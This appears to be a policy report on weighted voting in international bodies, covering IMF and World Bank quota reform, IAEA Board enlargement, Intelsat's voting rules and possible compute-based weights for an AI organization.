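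Krochmal upheld the rule because it was established custom and because those who would pay more for the caretaker deserved more say. But he then found that part of the salary would come from a fund to which everyone contributed per person, and he calculated that the candidate's supporters would pay most of the salary. The case shows that the result can depend on which payments are counted, since the same 40 people lost when all dues were counted and won when only the payments for this job were.

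O'Neill and Peleg give three reasons to prefer their method to basic votes. First, founders can agree on it more easily, because "more than half" of each count is an obvious place to settle, while basic votes require them to bargain over what fraction of the votes to share equally. Second, it has symbolic value, since it treats states as equals in one count and recognizes their different contributions in the other. Third, it cannot accidentally take power away from small members. Peleg proved that it always distributes power at least as equally as voting by weight alone, and that large members do at least as well as they would if every member had one vote.

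O'Neill and Peleg's earlier example of basic votes backfiring has five states with sizes of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 10. The table shows each state's Shapley-Shubik index under four rules.

| Rule | Smallest state | Each middle state | Largest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Votes by size | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| A quarter of votes as basic votes | 0% | 16.7% | 50% |
| Count and account | 15% | 15% | 40% |

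Under count and account, the largest state needs two partners instead of one, because two states are not a majority of five. Any two of the other four are enough, so the smallest state is as useful a partner as the middle ones. The other four can pass a decision without the largest state only if they all agree.

All the organizations that O'Neill and Peleg found with similar rules set at least one threshold above half. Decisions in OPEC's Special Fund, which helps developing countries, required approval from two-thirds of its members with 70% of the contributions. These higher thresholds favour the status quo, and the case for the method at 50% doesn't automatically apply to them. If both thresholds were below half, two opposing coalitions could both win.

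### Proposals for the IMF and World Bank

In 2003 Germany's development ministry suggested a double majority at the World Bank. Decisions on matters such as projects and staff would need both a majority of shareholders and a majority of developing countries. The existing rules would still apply to the Bank's finances and strategy, so that lenders would not lose confidence in the Bank. Jakobeit's paper developed the idea and proposed a two-year trial.

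A World Bank director must cast a constituency's votes as a block, which complicates a double majority. At the time, eight of the 24 directors represented both rich and poor countries. Jakobeit suggested that each of the eight cast two votes, one with the industrial countries and one with the developing countries. The first group would have had 13 directors and the second 19.

The paper does not settle how to count the majorities. In one place it refers to a majority among the directors in each group, and in another to a majority of all votes and a majority of developing countries' votes. The choice would matter a great deal to the United States, because if each of the 13 directors in the first group counted once, the American director would have no more say there than the director representing the Nordic and Baltic countries.

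Mohseni-Cheraghlou (2022), in *Inequality starts at the top*, proposes a broader reform covering both the IMF and the World Bank. Decisions would need one majority by shareholding and another by either number of countries or population. With over a third of the world's people, India and China would have great weight in a count by population but only two votes in a count of countries. He would also cap each member's quota so that no member had a veto, and require some minimum number of countries to block a proposal.

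One model is the Council of the European Union, which passes most laws with 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. A law that has enough states but falls short on population still passes unless at least four states oppose it. O'Neill and Peleg report that France opposed an early version of this rule in 1997. France and Germany had equal votes at the time, and the rule would have given Germany an advantage because of its larger population. The rule took effect in 2014. O'Neill and Peleg conclude that such rules are easier to adopt when an organization is new.

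Requiring a second majority gives more members a way to block decisions. If IMF loans also needed a majority of the 191 members, any 96 countries could block one, including the 96 smallest, which together have less than a tenth of the votes. Creditors might reasonably ask why members who provide so little of the money should be able to stop them from lending it.

O'Neill and Peleg reply that their method blocks only slightly more proposals than a simple majority does. They base this on theoretical calculations and records of UN votes. But most UN votes are on non-binding resolutions, so they are a poor guide to decisions about money. A rough calculation with the IMF's current votes, treating each member's vote as a coin toss, suggests that about 30% of coalitions would win both counts, compared with about half under a simple majority. That difference is more than slight, but the method is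 still less restrictive than a single threshold of 60%, at which about 22% of coalitions could win in 1999, and it would not give any single country a veto.

Jakobeit also answers that regional development banks already require separate majorities of members from their region without harming their credit. His examples provide weak support for his plan. At the Inter-American Development Bank, the special majorities apply to matters such as raising capital and choosing the president. Jakobeit would apply the double majority to the World Bank's individual loans, where the regional banks do not seem to use one, but not to its capital.

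Borrowers might also gain less from a second majority than they expect. They want loans with easier conditions, but a second majority would only let them block a loan, which would hurt the country that needs it. The threat might make creditors soften the conditions, though only if other borrowers were willing to leave a neighbour without money during a crisis. Creditors lose much less by refusing a loan. At the Multilateral Fund, the two sides were more evenly matched because donors needed developing countries to stop using the chemicals, and a blocked project could delay that.

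Permanent reform at either institution would require a treaty amendment, which the United States can block. Jakobeit proposed a trial partly because shareholders could agree to follow the new rule without changing the treaty. Mohseni-Cheraghlou's plan would be harder to adopt, because the United States would have to vote for an amendment that took away its own veto.

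## What happens to the weights when capability shifts

Members with something to lose can also obstruct changes that don't alter the voting rules. Economies grow at different rates and some countries build up nuclear industries, but an organization's votes and seats change only when its members agree, usually including those who would lose share. At the IMF, any change in quotas needs 85% of the votes, and no member's quota can fall without its consent.

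Votes in the IMF can lag far behind economic size. China accounts for roughly a sixth of world output at market exchange rates and about a fifth at PPP, but has only 6.08% of the votes. Japan has slightly more votes, although its economy is less than a quarter the size of China's. China's share was 2.22% in 1999 and has risen by an average of 0.15 percentage points a year since then. At that pace, China would need about seventy more years to reach a sixth of the votes.

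### What it would take for China to catch up

Since nobody can cut another member's quota, China's share rises only if its quota grows faster than the total. If every other quota stayed the same, China would have to triple its quota to raise its share from 6.4% to 17%. The total would grow by about 13%, and the American share would fall from 17.4% to 15.4%. With basic votes included, the United States would have about 14.6% of the votes, too few to block a decision that needs 85%.

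The United States could keep its veto by paying for a larger quota, but Japan and the European members would then lose even more share. They could block the increase, because Japan, Germany and France together have just over 15% of the votes.

After the governors vote, governments must consent to their new quotas in writing, and the American government needs the approval of Congress to do so. In December 2010, the governors approved the 14th general review of quotas, which doubled total quotas and moved more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing economies. The new quotas could not take effect until a treaty amendment on electing the Executive Board did, and that amendment needed American support. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015), dated 17 December 2015, proposed allowing another six months for consent. Congress approved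 the reform the next day, and the quotas took effect in January 2016, more than five years after the governors' vote.

Smaller members can consent late without holding up the others, because a member that doesn't consent keeps its old quota. The IMF's *Extension of the Periods for Consent to and Payment of Quota Increase* (2018) still allowed increases under the 11th review, which dates from 1998.

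### More money, same shares

The 16th review, which the governors approved in December 2023, would raise every quota by 50%, leaving members' shares unchanged. Total quotas would rise from about SDR 476 billion to SDR 715 billion. Many members would have supported a realignment of shares at the same time, according to an IMF statement reported by Context.ph, a news site. They settled for asking the Executive Board to work on one for the next review.

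The increase still stalled, because it takes effect only once members with 85% of quotas have consented. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had done so, including China, Japan and Germany but not the United States, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). Even if every other member had consented, the total would have been only about 82.6%, so the United States had a second chance to block the increase after it had passed the vote.

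According to the latest official information, from October 2026, the United States had still not consented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the IMF that month that the administration was working to secure approval from Congress (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). The IMF still listed the American quota at its old level. The deadline for consent had by then moved four times, and Yaregal (2026) reports in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* that it was now 15 November 2026. The Executive Board can extend the deadline by a simple majority, which is much easier for the IMF than bringing the quota changes into effect.

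Fear of losing votes cannot explain this delay, because an equal increase leaves every member's share unchanged. The expense is a more likely reason. The American quota would rise by SDR 41.5 billion, or about $54 billion, though the review would also reduce the credit that members provide through the New Arrangements to Borrow.

The IMF can delay changing quotas because it borrows from its members in the meantime. Votes also lag behind capability because these loans earn none. In October 2025 China held 6.4% of quotas but provided 8.7% of the New Arrangements to Borrow and 10.9% of the commitments under separate loan agreements between the IMF and individual members. The IMF described itself as adequately resourced, partly thanks to these loans, so members feel less pressure to settle the argument about quotas.

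### The Diriyah principles

The Executive Board was supposed to propose ways to realign shares, including a new formula, by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors the IMF and World Bank, noted that April that ministers had postponed the deadline to spring 2026 and were now asking only for principles to guide later discussions.

The IMF (2026) published the result in April 2026 as the Diriyah Guiding Principles, and its committee of finance ministers endorsed them the same month. Members agreed that quota shares should gradually come to better reflect their positions in the world economy, without "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. They also agreed to protect the quota shares of the poorest members. Any changes to the Executive Board would start from its size and composition in 2025, which makes it harder to abolish a seat.

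Members didn't define excessive change. If they treated two percentage points as the limit, China would need six reviews to get from 6.4% of quotas to 17%, and reviews usually take place about every five years. Gradual change protects members whose shares are shrinking, but it can keep votes permanently out of date if economies shift faster than the limit allows.

The principles also leave the formula open. Members couldn't agree on whether the 2008 version still meets its own standards, such as being simple and producing broadly acceptable results. They promised to work on a new one but set no date and chose no variables. Shares may depend on "other considerations deemed relevant by the membership" too, which leaves members much room to bargain over shares under any formula.

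The United States also wants a new formula. In April 2026 Bessent said in *Statement by Mr. Bessent* that any realignment must rest on one, and that the case for future reviews must depend on whether the IMF needs more money. In October he added that the IMF has enough money. If members accepted both points, they would have little reason to raise quotas at the next review, and they can hardly shift shares without raising quotas.

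In its *Communiqué* (2026), the G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates its positions on the IMF and World Bank, asked for faster progress and called for members to complete the 16th review. It said the main goal of reform must be more say for all emerging and developing economies. The BRICS group, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, similarly said at its 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro that realignment should not come at the expense of developing countries.

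Both groups also want shares to reflect the relative size of economies, and the two aims can conflict. If China gains ten percentage points, the other members must lose ten between them. Protecting the poorest leaves middle-sized developing countries at risk of losing share, especially those whose economies are growing more slowly than the world's. These countries can all gain only if rich countries give up enough to cover both China's increase and theirs.

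### The World Bank's 2025 review

World Bank members review their shareholdings every five years, and the 2025 review seems to have produced no new division of votes. Bessent welcomed its conclusion in April 2026 and supported only "practical, low-cost efforts" to strengthen the voice of low-income countries. The G-24 was less satisfied and listed unfinished business that it wanted members to take forward before the Bank's October meetings, including preparations for the 2030 review.

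Most of the remaining argument concerned shares that the Bank had offered in 2018. A country has to buy its new shares before it gets the votes, and the deadline was 16 April 2026. The G-24 wanted to discuss what to do with the unallocated shares. Bessent asked members to help low-income countries buy as many of their shares as possible. A poor country can therefore negotiate a larger share and still not get the votes because it doesn't raise the money.

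The 2018 deal shifted some votes to China. In return for a bigger bank and more shares, China and other middle-income countries had to accept higher charges on their loans, according to Space War's *World Bank shareholders approve $13 bln capital increase* (2018). The United States backed the deal because it also curbed lending to richer borrowers. The negotiations took three years. Such bargains are easier at an institution that makes loans, because members can trade votes for something else they want.

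### New seats at the IAEA

The IAEA has mostly dealt with rising states by adding seats to its Board. An amendment to its Statute needs two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference, and then two-thirds of all members must formally accept it. Members have adopted four amendments to the Board's composition, three of which are in force.

The first amendment came in 1961, after African states complained that the Conference kept electing candidates from elsewhere. It added two elected seats, bringing the Board to 25. The Conference then failed to elect an African state again, so the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote until the amendment took effect in February 1963. Some members called this "second-class membership".

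In 1970 the Conference voted 54 to nine to enlarge the Board to 34 members. The Board would now designate the nine most advanced states in the world instead of five. Mayhew's lists of the members before and after the change show how little anyone had to give up. West Germany and Italy joined the designated members, and Brazil replaced Argentina, as the two take turns, but all the others kept their places. The amendment abolished the rotating seats for uranium producers and suppliers of assistance, but it added ten elected seats that those states could compete for. It took effect in June 1973.

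China joined the IAEA in 1984, and the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend adding another designated seat. The Conference adopted the amendment that year. It didn't take effect until 1990, but China took its seat at once.

The area rule in the old text probably allowed this. If China replaced India among the nine most advanced members, for example, India could stay on the Board as the most advanced member in the Middle East and South Asia. The Board would then have thirteen designated members instead of twelve, and no member would have to leave.

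The ease of this change annoyed states that had been asking for more elected seats since 1977. By Pakistan's count, members in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited an average of more than nine years between Board terms, compared with less than six elsewhere. The United States replied that technology and financial support should count alongside geography. Niger thought it absurd that regions with major uranium producers could not make themselves heard. In 1982 Nigeria suggested redistributing the existing seats instead of adding more, but the proposal led to no change.

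The industrial countries also had practical objections. When other members proposed a Board of 44, the United States warned in 1987 that a board that large would find it harder to reach consensus, cost more to run and become more like a legislature. These are reasonable concerns about an executive board, but the United States had not raised them about China's seat, which added only one member.

### The 1999 amendment and its two conditions

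In October 1999 the General Conference agreed to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, which would raise designated seats from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25. The advanced states would therefore get five of the eight new seats, even though the long campaign had been about elected seats.

The amendment is still not in force. By July 2025, 68 members had accepted it, out of the 120 needed. The threshold is two-thirds of the membership, so it rises as membership grows. At recent rates the amendment would never take effect, because the threshold has risen by about 1.3 a year since 2007, when it was 96, while acceptances rose by only one a year between 2017 and 2025.

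Delay matters more as the membership grows. The IAEA's board included 38% of the agency's members in 1957 and 33% in 1973, but only 19% in 2025. With 43 seats, it would include 24%.

Even with 120 acceptances, the amendment would also need the Board to adopt a list that assigns every member to one of the eight areas, and the General Conference to confirm it. Both votes require 90% of the members present and voting. If every member votes, four of the 35 Board members or 19 of the 180 Conference members can block the list.

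Members set the threshold this high because of a dispute over which area Israel belonged to. The Arab states were willing to enlarge the Board, but would not accept a list that put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before there was peace in the region. In 1999 Slovenia proposed the 90% threshold, together with a rule that later changes to the list would need consensus in every area affected. The compromise let members adopt the amendment without settling where Israel belonged, but they must settle that before they can use the new seats.

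Officially, no list exists. When Mayhew asked governments whether there was even a draft, some said it would be too sensitive to write one, while others said there were several.

### States without an area

Under the present rules, a state that belongs to no area group cannot win an elected seat. The groups decide whom to admit, and the IAEA's staff cannot make them accept a state, even one located in their area. In 2023 Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 members in this position, and in September 2026 there were still 12. Most of them have not accepted the 1999 amendment, although it requires a list that would assign them to an area.

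Despite its uranium output, Kazakhstan had spent about thirty years trying to join a group. In 2023 the Conference voted 99 to two, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to be flexible. Sympathetic states later jointly suggested that an area that had not answered an application should give up one elected seat, one time only, to a state without an area. They also drew up possible placements, which put Kazakhstan in Eastern Europe. Neither proposal made much progress.

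Shortly before the 2025 Conference, Kazakhstan announced that it would run for the Far East's elected seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. Some members feared that the dispute would dominate the meeting. After hurried negotiations, held largely on the conference floor, members agreed to let Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan into the Far East group unless somebody objected by November, and Kazakhstan then joined.

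The episode suggests that a capable state can speed up a change by threatening to disrupt an organization. Smaller states without an area can threaten less disruption. Kazakhstan also gained only the right to compete for a seat, and will compete with countries such as South Korea, which has no designated seat either.

### Why adding a seat is easier

The table compares how long each change took after members had agreed on it.

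| Change | Agreed | In use | Who could hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, two elected seats | 1961 | 1963 | A third of members |
| IAEA, enlargement to 34 | 1970 | 1973 | A third of members |
| IAEA, China's designated seat | 1984 | 1984 (in force 1990) | A third of members, but China did not have to wait |
| IAEA, enlargement to 43 | 1999 | Not yet | A third of members, or a tenth of votes on the list |
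| IMF, 14th review | 2010 | 2016 | The United States alone |
| IMF, 16th review | 2023 | Not by October 2026 | The United States alone |

These are only a few cases, and the organizations differ in more than their rules. The last stage was not always the slowest, since members argued for 22 years before adopting the 1999 amendment. But China's entry to the IAEA's Board points to several reasons why adding a seat can be easier than reallocating votes.

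One reason is that the loss is small and every member shares it. When the Board grew from 34 to 35, each existing member's share of its votes fell from 2.94% to 2.86%, and no member lost its seat. At the IMF, every percentage point China gains visibly reduces other countries' shares, and a small loss would end the American veto. A new seat also costs the other members nothing, whereas raising quotas means asking parliaments for money.

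The IMF has found it easier to add a board seat than to reallocate votes. In 2024 it added a third director for sub-Saharan Africa but left the realignment of quotas to the next review. Adding the director required no treaty amendment and took no votes from any member.

Adding seats works less well when many states want one. China was a single, obvious candidate, but each proposal for more African seats prompted other regions to ask for their own. Every added seat also makes a board slower, and adding seats doesn't remove states that have fallen behind.

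The IAEA's rules allow a much faster response. Designations last only a year and a state cannot veto the loss of its place, so the Board could replace a declining nuclear power without amending the statute, but in practice it renews nearly everyone.

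## Whether extra weight makes powerful states join and stay

Out-of-date votes and an American veto are easier to defend if they keep powerful states inside an organization. *Is power of veto vital to international cooperation?*, an article from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, explains why they might. Some states carry out decisions they dislike and need no special treatment. Others might not carry them out, so they get a bigger vote. A third group will never carry out a decision against its interests, and only a veto keeps these states cooperating.

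*Optimal voting rules for international organizations* builds a similar idea into a mathematical model of an organization that has to give its members a reason to act. For some parameter values, the best arrangement has exactly as many permanent and non-permanent members as the UN Security Council. This match with one council doesn't show that the veto kept any state in the UN. Cases in which a powerful state had a real choice about joining provide better evidence.

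### Intelsat and the American majority

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a communications satellite system by itself. Forethought reports that the US preferred an international system for the good publicity and was willing to give up some control in exchange. The result was Intelsat, which any member of the International Telecommunication Union could apply to join, though the Soviet Union stayed out at first.

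The founding text, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a percentage that reflected long-distance telephone traffic and determined its costs, ownership and votes. Newcomers could take up to 17% between them, which would shrink everyone else's share in proportion. The second column below shows the result if newcomers took the full 17%.

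| Votes (%) | At the start, 1964 | With newcomers at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Members were supposed to try for unanimity first. If they failed, a simple majority settled ordinary business, and the United States had enough votes to win alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellites, the budget and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, which in 1964 meant 73.5 votes. Nothing could pass without the United States, but for these decisions it also needed 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so it needed at least one European member.

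For some decisions about the first satellites, such as launches and contracts, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 after 60 days without a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the European members could delay the project for two months but couldn't stop it.

The cap on newcomers guaranteed the United States just over half the votes, however many countries joined. But once newcomers held 17%, they could supply the 12.5 votes themselves, and the European members could no longer block anything on their own.

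Votes were only part of the bargain. Comsat, the American company that held the 61%, also managed the system. In return, members shared inventions from the joint contracts royalty-free, except for rocket technology. When bids were equally good, contracts were to go to members' countries roughly in proportion to their shares.

The founders also agreed to renegotiate, aiming for permanent arrangements by 1970. These came into force in February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Votes now followed each member's use of the system, but Forethought reports a cap of 40% on the American share. A new assembly gave every state one vote. On the board, important decisions needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three governors. With 40% of the votes, the United States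 could prevent a two-thirds majority, but it still needed three other governors to join it to block a proposal.

The United States remained a member until Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A guaranteed majority probably helped bring it in, but can't explain why it stayed for 28 years after losing that majority.

The United States may have stayed partly because a satellite is little use without ground stations at both ends. It could launch a satellite alone, but it couldn't use it to telephone France unless France took part. COMSAT says in a history of its first fifteen years that access grew from five countries in 1965 to about 120 countries and territories. Each new one made the system more useful to the United States, whatever its share of the votes.

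### The seabed seat the United States never took

The United States refused to join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, largely because of its rules on deep-sea mining. A 1994 agreement rewrote those rules and offered the United States a place in one of the small chambers of the Seabed Authority's Council, but it still hasn't joined.

Forethought's explanation for this, that the United States wanted weighted votes, is too simple, because the Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement and asked the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate's foreign relations committee backed it in 2004 and 2007, with the support of George W. Bush's administration. The full Senate never voted on it. Approval needs two-thirds of the senators who vote, and in 2012 thirty-four of the hundred declared their opposition, enough to defeat it. Many opponents objected to American companies paying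 royalties to an international body at all, and more votes on its Council would not have removed that objection.

The offer was also much weaker than the one at Intelsat. The United States would have needed the support of two of the other three members of its chamber to block a decision. The case is good evidence that a modest privilege is not always enough, but weaker evidence about what a veto would have done.

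The United States has since begun acting outside the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine part of the Pacific. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state may license such mining by itself. In January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, finished a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining permits together.

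A mining company needs investors and buyers, some of whom may worry about a disputed permit, but unlike an international satellite service, it doesn't need a foreign government as a partner. The United States therefore gives up less by staying outside the Authority than it would have by staying out of Intelsat.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, suggests that powerful states sometimes accept little voting weight. By Forethought's figures, Europe has 45.6% of the votes, and the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea have 9.1% each, in line with their contributions. But the budget, changes to cost sharing and the admission of new members require unanimity, so each member has a veto over what it pays. Unanimity would be very hard to reach with 190 members, though it is manageable with ITER's seven.

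### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The next day the Treasury announced that the country was also leaving the Green Climate Fund. The table compares some of these bodies with others that were not on the list.

| How members decide | Leaving | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes or consensus | UN climate convention, Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, International Renewable Energy Agency | World Trade Organization, International Telecommunication Union |
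| Weighted votes | International Tropical Timber Organization | IMF, World Bank |
| Reserved seats, or seats split between two groups | Green Climate Fund | IAEA, Multilateral Fund |

The United States stayed in the two organizations where it has the most weight, as we would expect if extra votes keep powerful states in. But it also stayed in some where it has one vote like every other member, and it left the timber organization, where bigger traders have more votes, and the Green Climate Fund, where rich countries held half the seats.

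The subject each body works on explains the US withdrawals at least as well as its voting rule does. Many of the bodies on the list dealt with climate, clean energy, migration or women's rights, and the administration objected to that work. Weighted votes are most common in banks and funds, which the administration had other reasons to stay in. Separating the two explanations would require several climate bodies where the United States had a veto and several banks where it didn't. Leaving the IMF would also mean giving up a veto, which makes the usual argument that extra weight keeps powerful states in plausible, but a list of withdrawals isn't enough to confirm it.

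Extra weight might also help a government defend membership at home. *At What Cost?* (Brutger and Clark 2021) argues that Americans weigh an organization's cost against the influence the money buys, and that conservatives respond more strongly to influence. In the published version of the experiments, conservatives supported more funding when it secured American influence, while liberals who learned that money bought influence preferred to cut the funding. A veto may therefore make membership more popular with conservatives but less popular with liberals.

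### China and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

A powerful state with too few votes can also build its own organization. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013, when the US Congress had yet to approve the IMF's 2010 quota reform. The bank opened in January 2016, the month the reform took effect. In 2015, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, blamed Congress for pushing China towards creating the bank.

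The timing fits, but it is weak evidence. The AIIB finances roads, power and other infrastructure, which the IMF doesn't do. Its closer rivals are the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, where Japan and the United States are the largest shareholders. China also had large reserves to invest and construction companies looking for work abroad, and would have had both even with a fair share of the IMF's votes. Frustration over votes was probably one reason for the new bank, but not the only one.

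China didn't leave the older institutions either. Giving it too little weight in them led instead to a second bank, in which the United States has no vote.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China led the effort to create, uses weighted voting. China holds over a quarter of the votes and the most important decisions need 75%, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF. China evidently objected to its share of the votes in existing institutions rather than to weighted voting itself, as had the Arab states that founded their own monetary fund.

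Smaller rich countries accepted these terms. Forethought counts about 100 members, including Britain with around 3% of the votes and the Netherlands with around 1%. It takes this as a sign that such states can accept weighted voting, but adds that this may hold only for lenders, or only where members contribute a lot of money.

### What weaker states and their publics accept

Poor countries have stayed in the IMF for decades with hardly any votes. Their staying doesn't show that they find the arrangement fair, because a government that may need an emergency loan has few other lenders to turn to.

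Druschke and Nievas (2026) gathered data on more than 60 organizations since 1920 for *The Global Democratic Deficit*. They find that rich countries accumulate more power where votes have a fixed price, because the price is small relative to their economies. The World Inequality Database (2026) reports that 67% of IMF lending goes to countries politically aligned with the G7, a group of large rich democracies, though these countries have only 6% of the population. At the World Bank, the aligned countries get about 70% of the lending and have 52% of the developing world's population. There is no such pattern at the UN.

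A few very large loans, such as Argentina's, can account for much of the IMF figure, damning as it looks. The UN mostly does things other than lending, and neither comparison isolates the effect of votes. Still, the figures match what borrowers have long suspected.

Survey experiments measure more directly what people will accept. In 2019 Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, asked people to choose between imaginary versions of the UN. The versions differed on nine features, such as who had a veto and which decisions were binding, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. According to their summary in Good Authority, *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the sample was 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, drawn from online panels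 that matched each country's population by age, gender and region.

On average, people didn't want to abolish vetoes. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that people in China, Russia and the United States tended to favour keeping their own country's veto, while those in the other three countries were significantly less keen on the present arrangement. Both groups liked giving vetoes to more major countries, though Indians may well have had India in mind. The least popular option everywhere was to let decisions bind only the countries that accept them.

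So the public seems to tolerate privileges for some states, especially when its own state has them or might get them. But this survey doesn't test weighted votes at the IMF, and its respondents gave up nothing by choosing between hypothetical versions of the UN.

McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Descriptive Representation in International Organizations*, tested opinion about the IMF. They randomly divided people into three groups, all of which read a basic description of the IMF. The second group also read that recent reforms had shifted power from rich countries to developing ones, and the third also read that rich countries hold significantly more power. Everyone then rated a statement about working with the IMF. Argentines were asked about continuing their loan programme, Turks about seeking help, and Chinese respondents about supporting the IMF's role in the world economy.

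| | Argentina | Turkey | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,693 | 1,840 | 2,191 |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 10 |
| Reform message compared with inequality message | +0.10 | +0.20* | +0.38* |
| Reform message compared with no message | +0.02 | +0.14* | +0.30* |
| Inequality message compared with no message | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The effects were small. The gap between the two messages was about 5% of the scale in Turkey and 4% in China. In Argentina the gap became significant, at 0.16, only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as age. The Chinese participants were an online convenience sample, and the researchers dropped anyone who finished in under five minutes. Including these fast respondents made the effects somewhat weaker.

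The last row shows that telling people about the inequality did not significantly lower support in any of the three countries, perhaps because they already assumed it. This result may matter most to anyone defending unequal votes. Hearing that developing countries had gained power raised support in Turkey and China, and McDowell and colleagues trace this mainly to a belief that the IMF treats borrowers fairly, rather than to hopes of easier loans. The published version, *Developing-Country Representation and Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* (McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues, 2024), added South Africa and again found that more say for developing countries raised support.

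The reform message described a change without giving its size. The real reform, agreed in 2010, kept the American veto and slightly reduced Argentina's own share. People might have been less impressed if the message had included these details.

In an experiment on climate policy, with 1,600 people each in Germany and the United States, moving towards majority decisions made no significant average difference to how legitimate people thought an international institution was. Both countries are rich, and their citizens may not expect to be outvoted.

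Equal votes don't satisfy everyone either. Kauffmann (2025), in *Reforming multilateral institutions towards more justice in voice and representation*, observes that complaints of bias have grown even against organizations where each member has one vote and most decisions need consensus. She suspects that anger over the IMF and World Bank affects how people see these bodies, and that people judge them by results. Many governments also lack the staff and technical expertise to follow all the negotiations in which they have an equal vote.

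## Weighting votes by AI capability

The IMF's quota formula uses economic statistics that governments already publish. No comparable official statistics exist for AI, so the founders of an AI organization would first have to agree on what to measure. They could measure compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI models), chips, the quality of a country's best models, or spending. The United States leads on most of these, but by very different margins, and it is far behind Taiwan in chip manufacturing.

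### Compute

Several governments already use compute to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulators use compute as a proxy for capability because a model's capabilities are often unknown until it has been trained. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) also needs large, expensive data centres that are hard to hide. Belfield is writing about regulation, but the same advantages would help a voting formula.

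The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American lead is growing, and 78% of new compute went to the United States in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news story about Epoch's data.

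China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful. Researchers therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100, which performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second.

Power consumption would be easier to inspect, but weighting votes by it would favour countries with inefficient chips. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its compute at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's power supply for computing at 170 megawatts (MW), about 18% of the 946 MW that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives for Colossus 2. Elsewhere, Epoch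 AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, almost a third higher, and a discrepancy that large could decide a vote.

The measures below give very different results.

| Measure | United States | China | Other strong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | The rest of the world has about 18% |
| Data centres of all kinds, by number | 45% | Under 5% | The rest of the world has about half |
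| AI chips, by designer | Most | Small share | None |
| Leading AI chips, by place of manufacture | Small share | Small share | Taiwan makes nearly all |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Small by comparison |
| Best public model, March 2026 | First | 2.7 points behind | None |
| Rare earths needed for chips | At most 10% | About 90% | None |

In the data centre count, the American share comes from Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that no other country has a tenth as many data centres as the United States. This count is the crudest measure in the table, because it treats a small commercial site the same as Colossus 2. China also has few of the biggest sites, with three of the 60 largest AI data centres according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026).

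### The claims of chip-making states

American companies design the vast majority of AI chips. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei's share could fall by 2028 because it lacks fast memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory that year, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

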